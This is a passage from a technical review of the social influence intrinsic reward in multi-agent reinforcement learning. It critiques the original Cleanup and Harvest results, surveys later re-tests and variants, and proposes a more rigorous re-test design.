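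The multiples overstate what the influence reward contributed. Baselines that lack only this reward also beat plain A3C, but Jaques and colleagues show those baselines' results only as curves, without final scores. The overstatement matters most for the learned model in Cleanup. An early draft of the paper describes the prediction-only agents' reward in that game as high too, so some of the rise from 89 to 392 came from learning to predict others.

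The learned-model agents may also have trained for longer. The draft contains the same final scores as the finished paper, and it gives these agents 500 million training steps, compared with 300 million in the other two experiments. (On that count, their influence weight in Harvest reached its full value 45% of the way through training, not three-quarters.)

### Against inequity aversion

No version of the influence reward beats inequity aversion in both games. In Cleanup, the learned-model version scores 43% higher than inequity aversion, while influence through actions scores 31% lower and influence through messages 40% lower. In Harvest, influence through actions scores 43% higher than inequity aversion and influence through messages 27% higher, but the learned-model version scores 22% lower.

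Jaques and colleagues write that their agents outperform the earlier state-of-the-art results "in several cases", and they do in three of six comparisons. Their claim of "similar or superior performance" is overstated, because one of their scores is 166 against 275 for inequity aversion. They also call the higher scores significantly better, but they give only one number per game for inequity aversion and don't report how much its runs varied. However, their agents reached these scores without access to one another's rewards, which inequity aversion requires.

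The inequity aversion row may combine two methods. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, guilt worked best in Cleanup and envy worked best in Harvest. Jaques and colleagues don't say which variant each score came from. If they took the better one for each game, a fair comparison would also use the best influence version for each game, and influence would score about 43% higher in both.

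That comparison is more favorable to influence, but it doesn't show which version to choose for a new game. Hughes and colleagues at least explain why guilt suits a public goods game and envy suits a commons game. In their draft, Jaques and colleagues suggest that the learned model did well in Cleanup because it lets every agent influence every other, which gives more reward to learn from and more chance of two-way cooperation. But the message version does this too, and it had the lowest influence score in Cleanup.

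Fines complicate the comparison in Harvest. Hughes and colleagues' envious agents lost so much reward to fines that their collective reward was well below the number of apples they picked. Each fine takes 51 off the group's total reward. If the 750 came from envious agents, between six and seven fines per episode would account for the gap between 750 and 1,073. The influence agents might then have managed the apples no better and only fined one another less. Jaques and colleagues report only the combined reward, so checking this would require separate counts of apples and fines.

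The units of the quoted scores are also uncertain. Hughes and colleagues describe collective return as an average over players, but their formula divides the group's total by the number of steps. Jaques and colleagues use the group total itself. Edward Hughes and Joel Leibo worked on both papers, so the quoted scores have probably been put on the same scale, but neither paper confirms this.

### The best setting and five seeds

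A training run depends partly on chance, since the network starts with random weights and the agents sample their actions. Researchers therefore repeat a run with several random seeds, the numbers that determine these chance events. Jaques and colleagues randomly searched training settings, took the best one for each group, and tested it with five seeds.

Choosing the best of many noisy results tends to make a method look better than it is. Suppose that every setting of a method would earn 300 in the long run, and that the average of five runs has a standard deviation of 50. The best of 10 such averages will be about 377, and the best of 100 about 425. Running the winning setting again with new seeds would remove this bias. Jaques and colleagues don't say whether the five runs they report are the same ones they used to choose the setting.

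The bias would matter less if it raised every group's score equally. Jaques and colleagues say they made the comparison fair by using the same size of search for the settings all groups share, such as the learning rate and the entropy bonus. The influence groups also had settings of their own, including the influence weight, the length of its schedule and, in the first experiment, the number of influencers. If those settings meant extra trials, the influence groups had more chances of a lucky result. The inequity aversion scores come from a separate search in another paper.

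Five seeds also leave a lot of uncertainty. Jaques and colleagues draw 99.5% confidence intervals around their learning curves but give none for the final scores. By the standard formula for five independent runs, such an interval extends about 2.5 standard deviations on each side of the average. If single runs of a method in Harvest typically differed from their average by 100, the interval would extend 250 on each side. The learned model's lead of 103 over plain A3C could then easily be due to chance.

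The published intervals may be narrower than this. Jaques and colleagues compute them within a sliding window of 200 agent steps. If they counted every point in the window as a separate observation, the intervals would be too narrow, because neighbouring points on one learning curve come from nearly the same trained agents and provide far less information than separate runs.

As a check on their selection, Jaques and colleagues also plotted the average over each group's five best settings, with five seeds per setting. The influence groups kept their advantage in these averages of 25 runs, so the gains don't depend on a single lucky setting. They conclude that the method is robust to the choice of settings, but these five were still the best from a search. The paper doesn't report how many settings the search covered or how the others performed, so readers can't tell how well a typical setting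 would work without a search.

### Harvest runs with an idle agent

A simplified example shows why Jaques and colleagues dropped the Harvest runs in which one agent never learned to collect apples. The field starts with 100 apples and grows 0.8 new ones per step as long as any remain. Each agent that has learned to collect picks one apple every five steps, no matter how few are left.

- Five working agents pick 1 apple per step, which is 0.2 more than grows back. The field is bare after 500 steps, and the group has collected 500 apples, or 100 each.
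- Four working agents pick 0.8 apples per step, exactly what grows back. After 1,000 steps they have collected 800, or 200 each, and the idle agent has none.

The group with an idle agent collects 60% more, even though none of its members has learned to leave apples for later. The difference could be larger in the real game, because overpicking thins out a patch and apples grow back more slowly in a thinner patch.

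Leaving such runs out is reasonable, since including them would raise a method's score for failing to train an agent. But it also hides how often each method fails. If one method left an agent idle in three of five runs and another never did, the comparison would omit those three failures. Jaques and colleagues don't report how many runs they dropped from each group or whether they replaced them, so some Harvest averages may rest on fewer than five runs.

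The filter also removes only complete failures. An agent that picked a handful of apples would pass, although it would reduce harvesting pressure almost as much as an idle one. Jaques and colleagues say they followed Hughes and colleagues in dropping these runs, but *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* doesn't mention the practice. If the score of 750 includes runs with an idle agent, it is too high for a fair comparison.

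### Weighting the total by equality

Jaques and colleagues also tried a measure that takes account of how the reward is divided. It uses the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. For $N$ agents with total rewards $r^1,\dots,r^N$ and a collective reward of $R$, it is

$$G=\frac{1}{NR}\sum_{i<j}|r^i-r^j|.$$

The sum adds up the differences between the agents' rewards, counting each pair once. The coefficient is zero when everyone earns the same, and it rises as the shares become less equal. Jaques and colleagues multiply $R$ by $1-G$, so a group gets full credit only for a total that it divides equally. (The finished paper writes the formula with rewards at a single step, but the draft uses each agent's total, which makes more sense. At a single step, one agent may be the only one to have eaten an apple even in a perfectly equal group.)

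In the simplified field, the five working agents earn 100 each, so $G=0$ and the weighted score is 500. With an idle agent, the rewards are 200, 200, 200, 200 and 0. Four pairs differ by 200, which gives

$$G=\frac{4\times200}{5\times800}=0.2,$$

and a weighted score of $800\times0.8=640$. The run with the idle agent still wins. Equality weighting takes only a fifth off the score when one agent out of five gets nothing and the rest earn equal amounts, so it can't replace the filter.

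Fines can also push $G$ above 1. Jaques and colleagues state that $G$ lies between 0 and 1, but this holds only if no agent's total is negative, and a single fine subtracts 50 from its target's reward. If five agents finished with 60, 10, 10, 10 and −50, their total would be 40, but $G$ would be 2.2 and the weighted score would be −48.

On this measure, the influence agents again scored higher than plain A3C and the groups with the same networks but no influence reward. Their higher totals therefore did not come simply from fewer agents collecting more of the apples. But Jaques and colleagues don't report equality separately, so a large total could still compensate for a less equal division.

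### Agents trained on the group's reward

The clearest warning about collective reward comes from agents that Jaques and colleagues trained to increase it directly. Agent $k$ received

$$r_t^k=e_t^k+\eta\sum_{i\neq k}e_t^i,$$

where $e_t^i$ is agent $i$'s extrinsic reward and $\eta$ sets how much the others' rewards count. With $\eta=0$ the agent is selfish, and with $\eta=1$ it values everyone's apples equally. Jaques and colleagues searched values from 0 to 2 and found 0.85 best in both games.

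As they expected, these agents achieved a higher collective reward in both games, but they divided it extremely unequally. In Cleanup, every solution the search found with a collective reward above 20 left at least one agent with no reward of its own, and 20 is a low score, since even plain A3C reached 89. Jaques and colleagues plot these results but do not list final scores beside those of the influence agents.

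Under this reward, an agent that cleans for the whole episode picks no apples but receives 85 if the others eat 100. Staying at the river also saves it the time of walking to the field and back. A group can therefore do well by having some agents clean permanently while the rest eat.

In Cleanup, an agent that collects no apples might spend all its time cleaning, which lets the others harvest, or it might do nothing and receive credit for their work. The second case is the lazy-agent problem that led Hughes and colleagues to reject group rewards. Jaques and colleagues report that some agents never receive any reward, but they don't report what those agents do. The Harvest filter would therefore make little sense in Cleanup, because it could throw out a run on account of its most helpful agent.

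Three invented groups in Cleanup show how much the scores can leave out:

| Group | Individual rewards | Collective reward | Weighted by equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five take turns cleaning | 90, 90, 90, 90, 90 | 450 | 450 |
| Two always clean, three always pick | 0, 0, 200, 200, 200 | 600 | 360 |
| Two do nothing, three clean and pick | 0, 0, 200, 200, 200 | 600 | 360 |

The group that takes turns ranks last by collective reward but first by equality-weighted reward. Both measures use only the rewards, not the work that produced them, so neither can be used to distinguish the group with two dedicated cleaners from the group with two idlers.

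Hughes and colleagues argue in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* that no single number adequately describes a group whose members' interests partly conflict. They report collective return and equality separately, and also measure how agents behave. In Harvest, they track the average time at which agents collect rewards, which falls when a group depletes the apples early. In Cleanup, they count the waste cells that agents clean. Counting these cells for each agent would show whether the influence agents earned their higher scores by sharing the cleaning or by leaving it to one or two of the group.

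## What later tests and comparisons found

All the gains described so far come from a single team's experiments. Since then, other researchers have tested intrinsic rewards in the same two games, trained influence agents as a baseline for their own methods, and cited the original paper. Not all of this work counts as confirmation, because citations add no data and the value of a baseline run depends on how much effort the researchers put into it.

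*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) cites the influence paper, along with four others, for the claim that intrinsic rewards can improve a group's performance. It also states that influence agents outperform standard ones in Cleanup. Both statements describe the original result correctly, but they are based on the original runs and don't test it again. *PIMAEX* (Kölle, Tochtermann and colleagues, 2025) draws on influence rewards to design a reward for exploration, which doesn't test the original result either.

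### The Utrecht thesis

The closest thing to a re-run is Hugo Heemskerk's 2020 master's thesis at Utrecht University, *Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning*. He trained several types of agents in Cleanup and Harvest, with and without intrinsic rewards. He hoped to shorten training by combining empowerment with curiosity, a reward for encountering things the agent can't yet predict. The empowerment part was probably the influence reward or something close to it, since Jaques and colleagues call influence a form of empowerment and Heemskerk helped develop the public code that includes their learned-model agents.

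He found no conclusive evidence that intrinsic rewards significantly changed the results. He also found that PPO could not succeed in Harvest. He limited both findings to untuned PPO.

Heemskerk saw no clear gain, so his test did not reproduce the original result. It doesn't refute that result either, because he changed the training algorithm and did not search for good settings. Jaques and colleagues used A3C and reported the best runs from a search. Skipping the search affects every group, but influence agents have more settings that can go wrong. The best influence weight for the learned-model version was about four times as high in Harvest as in Cleanup, so one default value is unlikely to suit both games.

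The agents in Harvest may never have learned to collect apples, in which case the experiment could not test cooperation. Or they may have learned to collect apples and then stripped the patches, which is the failure the influence reward is supposed to prevent. If any of those agents had the influence reward, the result would be evidence against the method. Guo and colleagues showed that PPO can do well in Harvest when agents share a reward, so Heemskerk's agents may have needed better settings, a different reward or both.

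"No conclusive evidence" of an effect also doesn't rule one out, because noise can hide a real gain when there are only a few runs and their results differ widely.

### What the public code has been used to check

Eugene Vinitsky and Natasha Jaques wrote the first version of the public code, with help from Joel Leibo, Edward Hughes and Antonio Castañeda. It rebuilds both games and includes the model of other agents (MOA), so a user can train five MOA agents with one command.

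The notes in GitHub user timf34's copy of *Sequential Social Dilemma Games* include learning curves for untuned PPO in both games and the statement "As of yet, A3C remains untested." The curves therefore can't show that the code reproduces the published A3C scores, with or without influence. The rebuilt games may also behave differently from the originals, which could explain a different result from running the code.

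The main version of the *Sequential Social Dilemma Games* code now carries a deprecation warning. According to its Ecosyste.ms listing, the maintainers meant to reproduce an earlier, unpublished version of Melting Pot, Google DeepMind's collection of multi-agent games. DeepMind has since released Melting Pot, and the maintainers strongly recommend using it instead. That is sensible advice for new work, but re-testing the influence reward requires the old game rules.

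### How much selfish PPO agents vary

Another master's thesis, *Balancing of personal and group goals for agents using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhabinets, 2022), shows that a single comparison in Cleanup is weak evidence. Zhabinets trained three PPO agents without an influence reward for 80 million steps in a slightly modified version of the public code. When each agent learned from its own reward, the results varied so much between runs that he reported the best of three. In that run, the group collected 526 apples per episode. One agent went back and forth between the river and the field, while the other two stayed in the field and never cleaned.

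Jaques and colleagues reported scores of 89 for plain A3C and 392 for their best influence agents, with five agents in the group. Zhabinets's three selfish agents scored higher than both, but this doesn't show that they cooperated better, because he used different code, gave the agents no fining beam and picked the best run. Guo and colleagues, using PPO on yet another map, recorded an average return of 0 for selfish agents. Every claimed gain is measured against the score of a selfish group, which evidently varies a lot with the algorithm, the map, the number of agents and luck. To find out what influence adds, a researcher therefore has to train the selfish group in the same code.

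Zhabinets also tested a simple penalty for inequality. An agent that was more than 10% and more than 10 apples ahead of the others' average received less for its next apple:

| Deducted from the next apple | Apples per episode | Relative spread between agents |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 526 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 517 | 0.51 |
| 0.8 | 418 | 0.11 |

The spread here is the standard deviation of the agents' totals divided by their average. With the larger penalty, the agents divided the apples far more equally but collected fewer. Hughes and colleagues, however, found that guilt raised the total in Cleanup. The two results don't directly conflict, because Zhabinets used a different formula and compared the penalised agents with the best selfish run. The penalised runs were also more consistent, so they might have done better than an average selfish run. Still, the benefit of inequity aversion may depend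 on the set-up as much as the benefit of influence does.

### Influence agents as a baseline

In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained agents with the influence reward for comparison with their own method. Their method lets agents reward or punish one another, but the giver loses a tenth of the amount, so each agent has an incentive to leave rewarding and punishing to others. To counter this, they add a training objective that pushes agents that act alike in the game to reward and punish alike. They call this tendency homophily, the sociologists' word for people's preference for others like themselves.

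Dong and colleagues compared their method with influence rewards, inequity aversion, selfish actor-critic agents, and Yang and colleagues' method, in which agents also reward one another. They tested each method with five seeds, in Cleanup with three, five and ten agents and in Harvest with ten.

Dong and colleagues' own agents learned stable cooperation in about 5 million steps. Inequity-averse agents were erratic in five-agent Cleanup and did not learn to cooperate in Harvest. Dong and colleagues write that the influence reward can produce cooperation but typically needs 100 million samples, which would make it about twenty times as slow as their method. They plot the influence agents' rewards but do not state final scores.

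This is limited evidence about influence. The figure of 100 million comes from the original paper, so the sentence may repeat the earlier finding instead of reporting the new runs. If the influence agents trained for only as long as the new method needed, they had little chance to succeed. On the schedule of the original learned-model runs, the influence weight after 5 million steps would be about an eighth of its full value in Cleanup and 2% in Harvest, so agents would still be learning mostly from the game's own reward.

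Dong and colleagues used the developers' code for influence and inequity aversion, with settings already tuned for the public versions of the games, which is better than using arbitrary settings. But they then changed the games, and the same settings may not work in the new versions. The table lists their versions of Cleanup and those of Yang and colleagues. In the original experiments, five agents played episodes of 1,000 steps.

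| Comparison | Agents | Map | Steps per episode | Chance of new waste per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues, small | 3 | 10×10 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Dong and colleagues, medium | 5 | 25×18 | 100 | 0.05 |
| Dong and colleagues, large | 10 | 48×18 | 100 | 0.05 |
| Yang and colleagues, small | 2 | 7×7 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Yang and colleagues, larger | 2 | 10×10 | 50 | 0.5 |

In the medium and large versions, waste appeared a tenth as often as in the original game, so a clean river stayed clean for longer. Dong and colleagues also removed the turning actions and fixed every agent to face upwards. An agent could still signal as the purple agent had, by moving only when pursuing an apple.

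Harvest also became more forgiving. An empty spot with one apple nearby refilled with probability 0.05 per step, ten times the original 0.005. With three or more apples nearby, the probability was 0.1 instead of 0.05. A nearly bare patch could therefore recover faster, although ten agents were now picking from the field instead of five.

Dong and colleagues had less reason to improve the influence agents than to improve their own. Even in good faith, researchers keep adjusting a new method until it works, and they usually stop working on a baseline once it runs. Dong and colleagues report that a cost of a tenth kept their agents from paying too little or too much, which suggests that they tried other values. They don't describe adjusting the influence weight for the new maps. A poor result for a baseline is therefore weak evidence against it, and a good result counts for more because the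 baseline had little tuning.

When Dong and colleagues removed the homophily objective, their agents did worse than every baseline in Cleanup with five and with ten agents. Agents trained with the influence reward therefore did better than agents that could reward one another directly. But selfish actor-critic agents did too, so the result probably reflects how badly such direct rewards can go wrong rather than any special strength of influence.

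The methods also give agents different powers. Agents in the new method could make cleaning profitable by paying for it, and in the final stage three agents picked apples and paid two others to clean. Influence agents could change what others did only through their own behaviour. A higher score for the paying agents would show that payments are effective, but an influence reward might still be the best option where payments aren't allowed.

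### An indirect comparison

Yang and colleagues introduced LIO (Learning to Incentivize Others), in which an agent learns what rewards to give other agents by working out how those rewards will change the other agents' next policy update, and how that change will affect its own reward from the game. In Cleanup, one LIO agent cleaned the river while the other picked almost all the apples and rewarded the first for cleaning. Two LIO agents collected more reward than two inequity-averse agents, and nearly as much as a centralised program trained on the group's total reward. The study did not train any influence agents.

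Yang and colleagues read two scores off other papers' graphs to compare LIO with influence. In the original five-agent Cleanup, inequity aversion reached about 250 after 160 million steps, while influence reached 200 after 300 million. The team suggests that LIO would compare favourably with influence if it used the same learning algorithm, because LIO beat inequity aversion in their own experiments and inequity aversion seemed to beat influence.

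The ranking depends on which version of influence the comparison used. The score of 200 is consistent with influence through actions, which finished at 190. The learned-model agents finished well above 250, though perhaps after 500 million steps. If the comparison used the learned-model version, influence would rank above inequity aversion, and the argument would no longer show how LIO compares with influence.

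Even with the lower score, the argument depends on a ranking from one version of Cleanup holding in another. LIO beat inequity aversion with two agents on maps of at most 10 by 10 cells, where each agent could see the whole map. An agent that can see every apple can't be alerted to an unseen one by another agent's move, so influence might lose much of its value on such a map. It might also help in some other way, but scores from five agents with a partial view can't show which is true.

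Yang and colleagues were fairly careful with the baselines they ran. In Cleanup, they searched the same ranges of learning rates and exploration settings for every method, but kept the inequity aversion weights fixed. Including an influence agent in that search would have given a much better comparison than two numbers from published graphs.

### SocialJax as a test bed

Long training times may explain why re-tests are scarce. Dong and colleagues took about 115 hours to train ten agents for 5 million steps in Cleanup, running one copy of the game at a time. At that speed, 500 million steps would take about sixteen months. Running many copies in parallel, as A3C does, shortens the wait, but the computing still costs money.

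Testing the influence reward could take less computing time with SocialJax, a benchmark suite that Guo and colleagues built in JAX, a programming library that can run many copies of a game at once on a graphics processor. SocialJax includes Cleanup and both an open and a closed version of Harvest, and users can choose between individual rewards and a reward that all agents share. A test would add the influence reward to the individual rewards. Comparing its results with the existing PPO results for individual and shared rewards would then show how much of the gap between those two the influence reward can close.

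The suite uses different maps from the original study, so a failure there would show that the benefit didn't carry over to another version of the game, not that the original scores were wrong. Whether the benefit carries over may matter more than the original scores to somebody considering the method.

### A decisive re-test

A re-test of the published claim should start with A3C and the original rules, including long episodes, partial views and the fining beam. Plain A3C should score close to the published 89 in Cleanup and 485 in Harvest before anyone adds an influence reward. If it scores 500 in Cleanup, the rebuilt game is probably different or easier, and a comparison in it would test a new claim.

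The learned-model version is the most useful one to re-test because agents can use it without access to one another's networks. Its gain could have several causes, so the experiment needs a separate group for each:

| Group without a true influence reward | What a lead for influence over this group would show |
|---|---|
| Plain A3C | The complete method helps |
| A3C that sees the others' last actions | The gain doesn't come from this extra information alone |
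| The same, with a model that predicts the others | Learning to predict isn't enough |
| The same, with fixed pay for each agent in view | Staying close together isn't enough |
| The same, with influence-sized rewards at shuffled times | The reward has to match actual influence |

Adding the influence group and inequity aversion would make seven groups. Each should get the same number of trial runs for tuning, and any extra settings, such as the influence weight and its schedule, would have to be tuned within that number. Ideally, researchers with no stake in any of the methods would do the tuning. They should then discard the tuning scores and retrain with the best settings and new seeds. The controls should also run once with the influence group's settings.

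A standard formula gives the number of seeds per group:

$$n\approx\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the true difference between two methods and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of single runs. The constants set a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. In Harvest, the learned-model agents led plain A3C by 103. If $\sigma$ is about 100, the formula gives 15 seeds, or 16 after a correction for small samples. With the original five seeds, the chance of detecting a difference of that size would be only about 30%. Detecting a lead of 50 over a stronger control would take more than 60 seeds.

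Running seven groups in two games, with 16 seeds each, would take 224 runs, or 112 billion steps at 500 million steps per run, before any tuning. To save computing, researchers could start with Cleanup, where the learned-model agents had their largest reported gain, and continue to Harvest only if the gain appears again.

The researchers should keep every run in the results, including Harvest runs in which an agent never learns to collect apples. Such runs raise the collective reward, so the researchers should also report the lowest individual reward in each group, which would reveal an idle agent. They should count apples, fines and cleaned waste separately. They should also choose the main measure and the comparisons before training starts, because with this many groups and counts, some difference will look impressive by chance.

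They could then repeat the experiment with PPO and the same amount of tuning. If the influence reward helped under A3C but not under PPO, Jaques et al. and Heemskerk could both be right, and the benefit would depend on the learning algorithm. If it helped under both, Heemskerk's unclear result would most likely have come from the lack of tuning. If influence agents under A3C did no better than agents that only predict one another, the original gain would seem to have come from the search for settings or from chance.

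## When influence helps cooperation, and how later rewards changed it

A re-test could show whether the influence reward raises the collective reward in Cleanup and Harvest, but not whether it would in another game. That depends on why influence should lead to cooperation. Jaques and colleagues argue that agents can't coordinate without influencing each other. For example, two agents handling one object together have to respond to each other's movements. The influence reward encourages such responses, so Jaques and colleagues expect it to push agents towards coordination.

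At most, this shows that coordination requires influence, and even that has exceptions. Five agents that cleaned the river on a fixed rota would cooperate well in Cleanup without responding to one another, so their influence would be zero. Influence also doesn't imply cooperation, since two boxers respond closely to each other's movements without cooperating.

### No term for the other agent's welfare

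The influence reward compares two sets of action probabilities, and the other agent's reward doesn't enter the calculation. Suppose an agent stands near another agent's route to an apple. It stays put on 80% of steps, moves out of the way on 10% and blocks the route on 10%. The other agent heads for the apple with probability 0.9 if the route is clear, 0.1 if it is blocked and 0.5 if the first agent stays put. Its marginal probability of heading for the apple is 0.5, and the influence reward is

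$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5}\approx0.37$$

for moving out of the way and exactly the same for blocking. Staying put earns nothing.

Only the extrinsic reward can then favour helping over hindering, or the reverse. An agent that fires its fining beam at another agent loses 1 reward if it hits. At the influence weight that the learned-model agents used in Harvest, 2.521, a fine that changed one agent's behaviour as much as in this example would earn 0.93 in influence reward, slightly less than the agent lost by firing. If the fine changed two agents' behaviour this much, the influence reward would exceed the loss. An agent that blocks a route loses only time.

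Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may be able to influence another in a non-cooperative way, and that the outcome may depend on the game and on the balance between the two rewards. In their experiments, influence did increase cooperation in two games where cooperation is hard to achieve. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) likewise describes the reward as not depending on whether influence benefits the influencer or its targets.

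Hindering another agent can also help the group. In Harvest, an agent that blocks another from reaching the last apple in a patch hurts that agent but saves the patch. In the simplified field described earlier, if five working agents lost a fifth of their picking time by getting in one another's way, they would pick only as fast as the apples grew and would collect 800 instead of 500. Some of the published gain in Harvest could have come from this kind of interference, without any agent learning restraint. Checking this would require counting how often agents blocked one another.

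The reward is therefore most likely to favour cooperation when helpful actions are also the most influential ones, as in Box trapped, or when the influenced agent can ignore influence that doesn't help it, as with messages. The reward formula doesn't create either condition, so a designer has to know in advance that the game meets one of them.

### An adversary that seeks influence

A computer-controlled villain shows how easily influence can serve harmful ends. Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018), in *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, built an adversary for a turn-based dungeon game. On each turn it chooses the action that maximises

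$$\alpha_A\,\mathfrak E^A+\alpha_P\,\mathfrak E^P+\alpha_T\,\mathfrak E^T.$$

Here $\mathfrak E^A$ is the adversary's expected empowerment, $\mathfrak E^P$ is the player's, and $\mathfrak E^T$ is transfer empowerment, the most influence that the adversary's actions could have on what the player will perceive. The default weights were 0.5, −0.5 and 0.1, so the adversary tried to increase its own options, reduce the player's and, to a lesser degree, keep influence over the player.

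The influence term by itself roughly keeps the adversary near the player, which is why Guckelsberger and colleagues included it. On a platform surrounded by lava, the complete adversary moved up to the player and also blocked it. When the adversary could push, it pushed the player into the lava and stopped it from climbing back. When it could also heal the player, it still pushed the player in, then kept it alive with too little health to escape.

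Most of this hostile behavior comes from the negative weight on the player's empowerment. Earlier work used the same framework to produce helpful companions by raising the player's empowerment instead. The better evidence about influence comes from a level with remote-controlled turrets, where transfer empowerment was highest on and around the triggers that let the adversary shoot the player. An agent seeking only influence over the player would therefore have gone to the same places as one trying to harm the player.

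The study is limited as evidence about learned behaviour because the adversary did not learn, the experimenters controlled the player, and they reported qualitative observations rather than scores. The adversary also sought potential influence rather than actual influence.

### Cooperation through imitation

Another way to get selfish agents to cooperate is to surround them with agents that return good and bad treatment alike. Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, tried this in Cleanup and Harvest. Each group had one innovator, which learned only from its own extrinsic reward, and four imitators, which also received an intrinsic reward for being as "nice" as the innovator:

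$$-\big(N(T_{\text{im}})-N(T_{\text{inv}})\big)^2.$$

$T_{\text{im}}$ and $T_{\text{inv}}$ are the imitator's and the innovator's behaviour so far in the episode, and $N$ is a running score of niceness in which older actions count for less. In one version, the researchers wrote the score by hand. For Cleanup it counted the waste an agent had removed, and for Harvest it rated each apple an agent took by how many others were left nearby. If the innovator has removed three pieces of waste and an imitator none, the imitator's penalty before scaling is 9, and removing one piece reduces it to 4.

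In the other version, each imitator learned what counts as nice. A network estimated the imitator's own future reward from the innovator's situation, once with the innovator's action included and once without. The niceness of the action is the difference,

$$n(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s),$$

which is positive if the action leaves the imitator better off than expected and negative if it leaves it worse off. The imitator then applied the same network to its own actions.

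In the made-up version of Cleanup, each cleaner adds two apples to everyone's harvest but gives up five. If $k$ imitators follow a selfish innovator's example, cleaning brings the innovator $2(1+k)-5$ apples. It loses 3 apples alone, gains 1 with two followers, and gains 5 with all four, so cleaning is in its own interest if at least two others follow.

In the real Cleanup, both versions earned far more than groups of selfish agents and removed more waste. In a representative episode, the innovator periodically led several imitators to the river. In Harvest, Eccles and colleagues measured the average time at which agents picked apples, as a fraction of the episode. Even picking would give 0.5, but selfish agents reached only 0.1 because they stripped the field early. Groups with imitators collapsed in the same way early in training, then recovered and collected more apples.

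Two further tests in Cleanup support the explanation. When several copies of a trained innovator continued learning together without imitators, cleaning and collective reward soon fell. Agents that only copied the innovator's policy did no better than selfish ones, probably because copying a policy over many episodes doesn't teach an agent to respond to what the innovator does within an episode. However, the learned version still needed some pressure towards the innovator's policy, because results varied between random seeds without it.

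Influence occurs in these groups, but no agent earns a reward for it. Eccles and colleagues measured it only after training, with a separate network that learned to predict the agents' actions. The connection strength from innovator to imitator was 0.97 with the handwritten score and 0.35 with the learned one, compared with 0.27 between selfish agents. This measure reflects how useful one agent is for predicting another, so it is weaker evidence of causation than the counterfactual calculation in the influence reward.

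The influence reward also goes to an agent that changes others' behavior in any direction, while the imitation reward goes to an agent that responds in one particular way. The learned niceness score distinguishes harm from help, which a KL divergence can't do. In a simpler two-player game called Coins, the network gave an average score of −0.35 to taking the other player's coin, which lowers that player's reward by 2, and a score of almost exactly zero to taking one's own coin.

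The learned version of imitation needs access to the innovator's observations and actions, and it works only in symmetric games, where both agents have the same options and payoffs. A designer also has to supply the imitators. Four of the five agents in these groups had a built-in motive to reciprocate, so the experiments show that reciprocators can make one selfish agent behave better, but they don't show that selfish agents will become reciprocators.

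### Paying for potential influence

Several teams have since changed the influence reward, but they tested most of the new versions in games where every agent receives the team's reward. An agent that obstructs a teammate then also reduces its own extrinsic reward, which gives it a reason to consider its teammates that the influence formula doesn't. Success in these games shows that a reward helps agents coordinate, but it doesn't confirm the original claim that influence can overcome a conflict of interest.

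One of these changes deals with the reward's dislike of fixed habits, which becomes a cost once an agent has found a good policy. van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*, therefore replaced actual influence with potential influence:

$$\mathcal E^{k\to j}(s_t)=\max_{\omega^k} I\big(a_{t+1}^j;a_t^k\mid s_t\big).$$

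The maximum is over hypothetical policies $\omega^k$, which agent $k$ need not follow, so $k$ loses nothing by acting predictably. This reward goes to agent $j$, the influencee, instead of the influencer, and trains $j$ to stay responsive rather than rely on its partner behaving exactly as in training.

Because the number of pairs grows quickly with group size, van der Heiden and colleagues also tried joint empowerment, the most influence all the agents together could have on the game's next state. They acknowledge that empowerment does not measure whether a reaction is good, and they rely on the game's own reward to select useful reactions.

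All their tests used a shared reward. In one, a speaker used five symbols to guide a listener to one of six landmarks, past obstacles that only the speaker could see. In another, three agents had to cover three landmarks without colliding. The comparison included the original influence reward and two standard algorithms: DDPG, in which agents learn independently, and MADDPG, in which training uses all agents' observations. The figures are percentages.

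| Agents | Listener reaches target | Listener hits obstacle | Landmarks covered | Collisions between agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 30.1 | 60.8 | 69.3 | 50.0 |
| MADDPG | 40.5 | 49.4 | 80.5 | 53.3 |
| Influence reward | 31.5 | 51.2 | 61.9 | 70.3 |
| Potential influence between pairs | 61.1 | 31.1 | 89.9 | 43.3 |
| Joint empowerment | – | – | 95.9 | 13.3 |

In an easier version of the speaker's task, with three landmarks and no obstacles, potential influence brought no advantage over MADDPG. In a driving game with three cars, joint empowerment reduced collisions at junctions from 12.7% to 5.6%, but that comparison didn't include the influence reward.

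Agents with the original influence reward collided more than any others, including agents that learned independently. Getting in a teammate's way changes what the teammate does, so the reward may have encouraged this even though collisions hurt the whole team. Poor tuning could also explain the high collision rate, as with any baseline.

In a social dilemma, an agent trained to be responsive might also be easy to exploit. Van der Heiden and colleagues suggest applying their idea to competition by having agents minimise their opponents' empowerment, as the dungeon villain did.

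### The quality of influence

Fayad and Ibrahim (2021), in *Influence-Based Reinforcement Learning for Intrinsically-Motivated Agents*, object that the original reward ignores the "quality" of influence. Their influencer considers how its behaviour affects its teammates' progress. The calculation uses each teammate's critic, a network that estimates the teammate's future reward:

1. The program copies each teammate's critic.
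2. It trains the copies on experience in which the influencer always makes the same observation and takes the same action. This simulates the influencer repeating that behaviour.
3. It measures the gap between each copy's estimate and a target, which is the teammate's reward at this step plus the discounted estimate for the next.
4. The influencer learns to make the average squared gap small, while also pursuing its own reward.

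For $n-1$ teammates, the quantity to minimise is

$$F=\mathbb E\left[\frac1{n-1}\sum_{i}\Big(Q^i_{\text{copy}}-\big(r^i+\gamma Q^i_{\text{target}}\big)\Big)^2\right],$$

where $r^i$ is teammate $i$'s reward and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Fayad and Ibrahim interpret a small gap as a sign that teammates are close to their goals.

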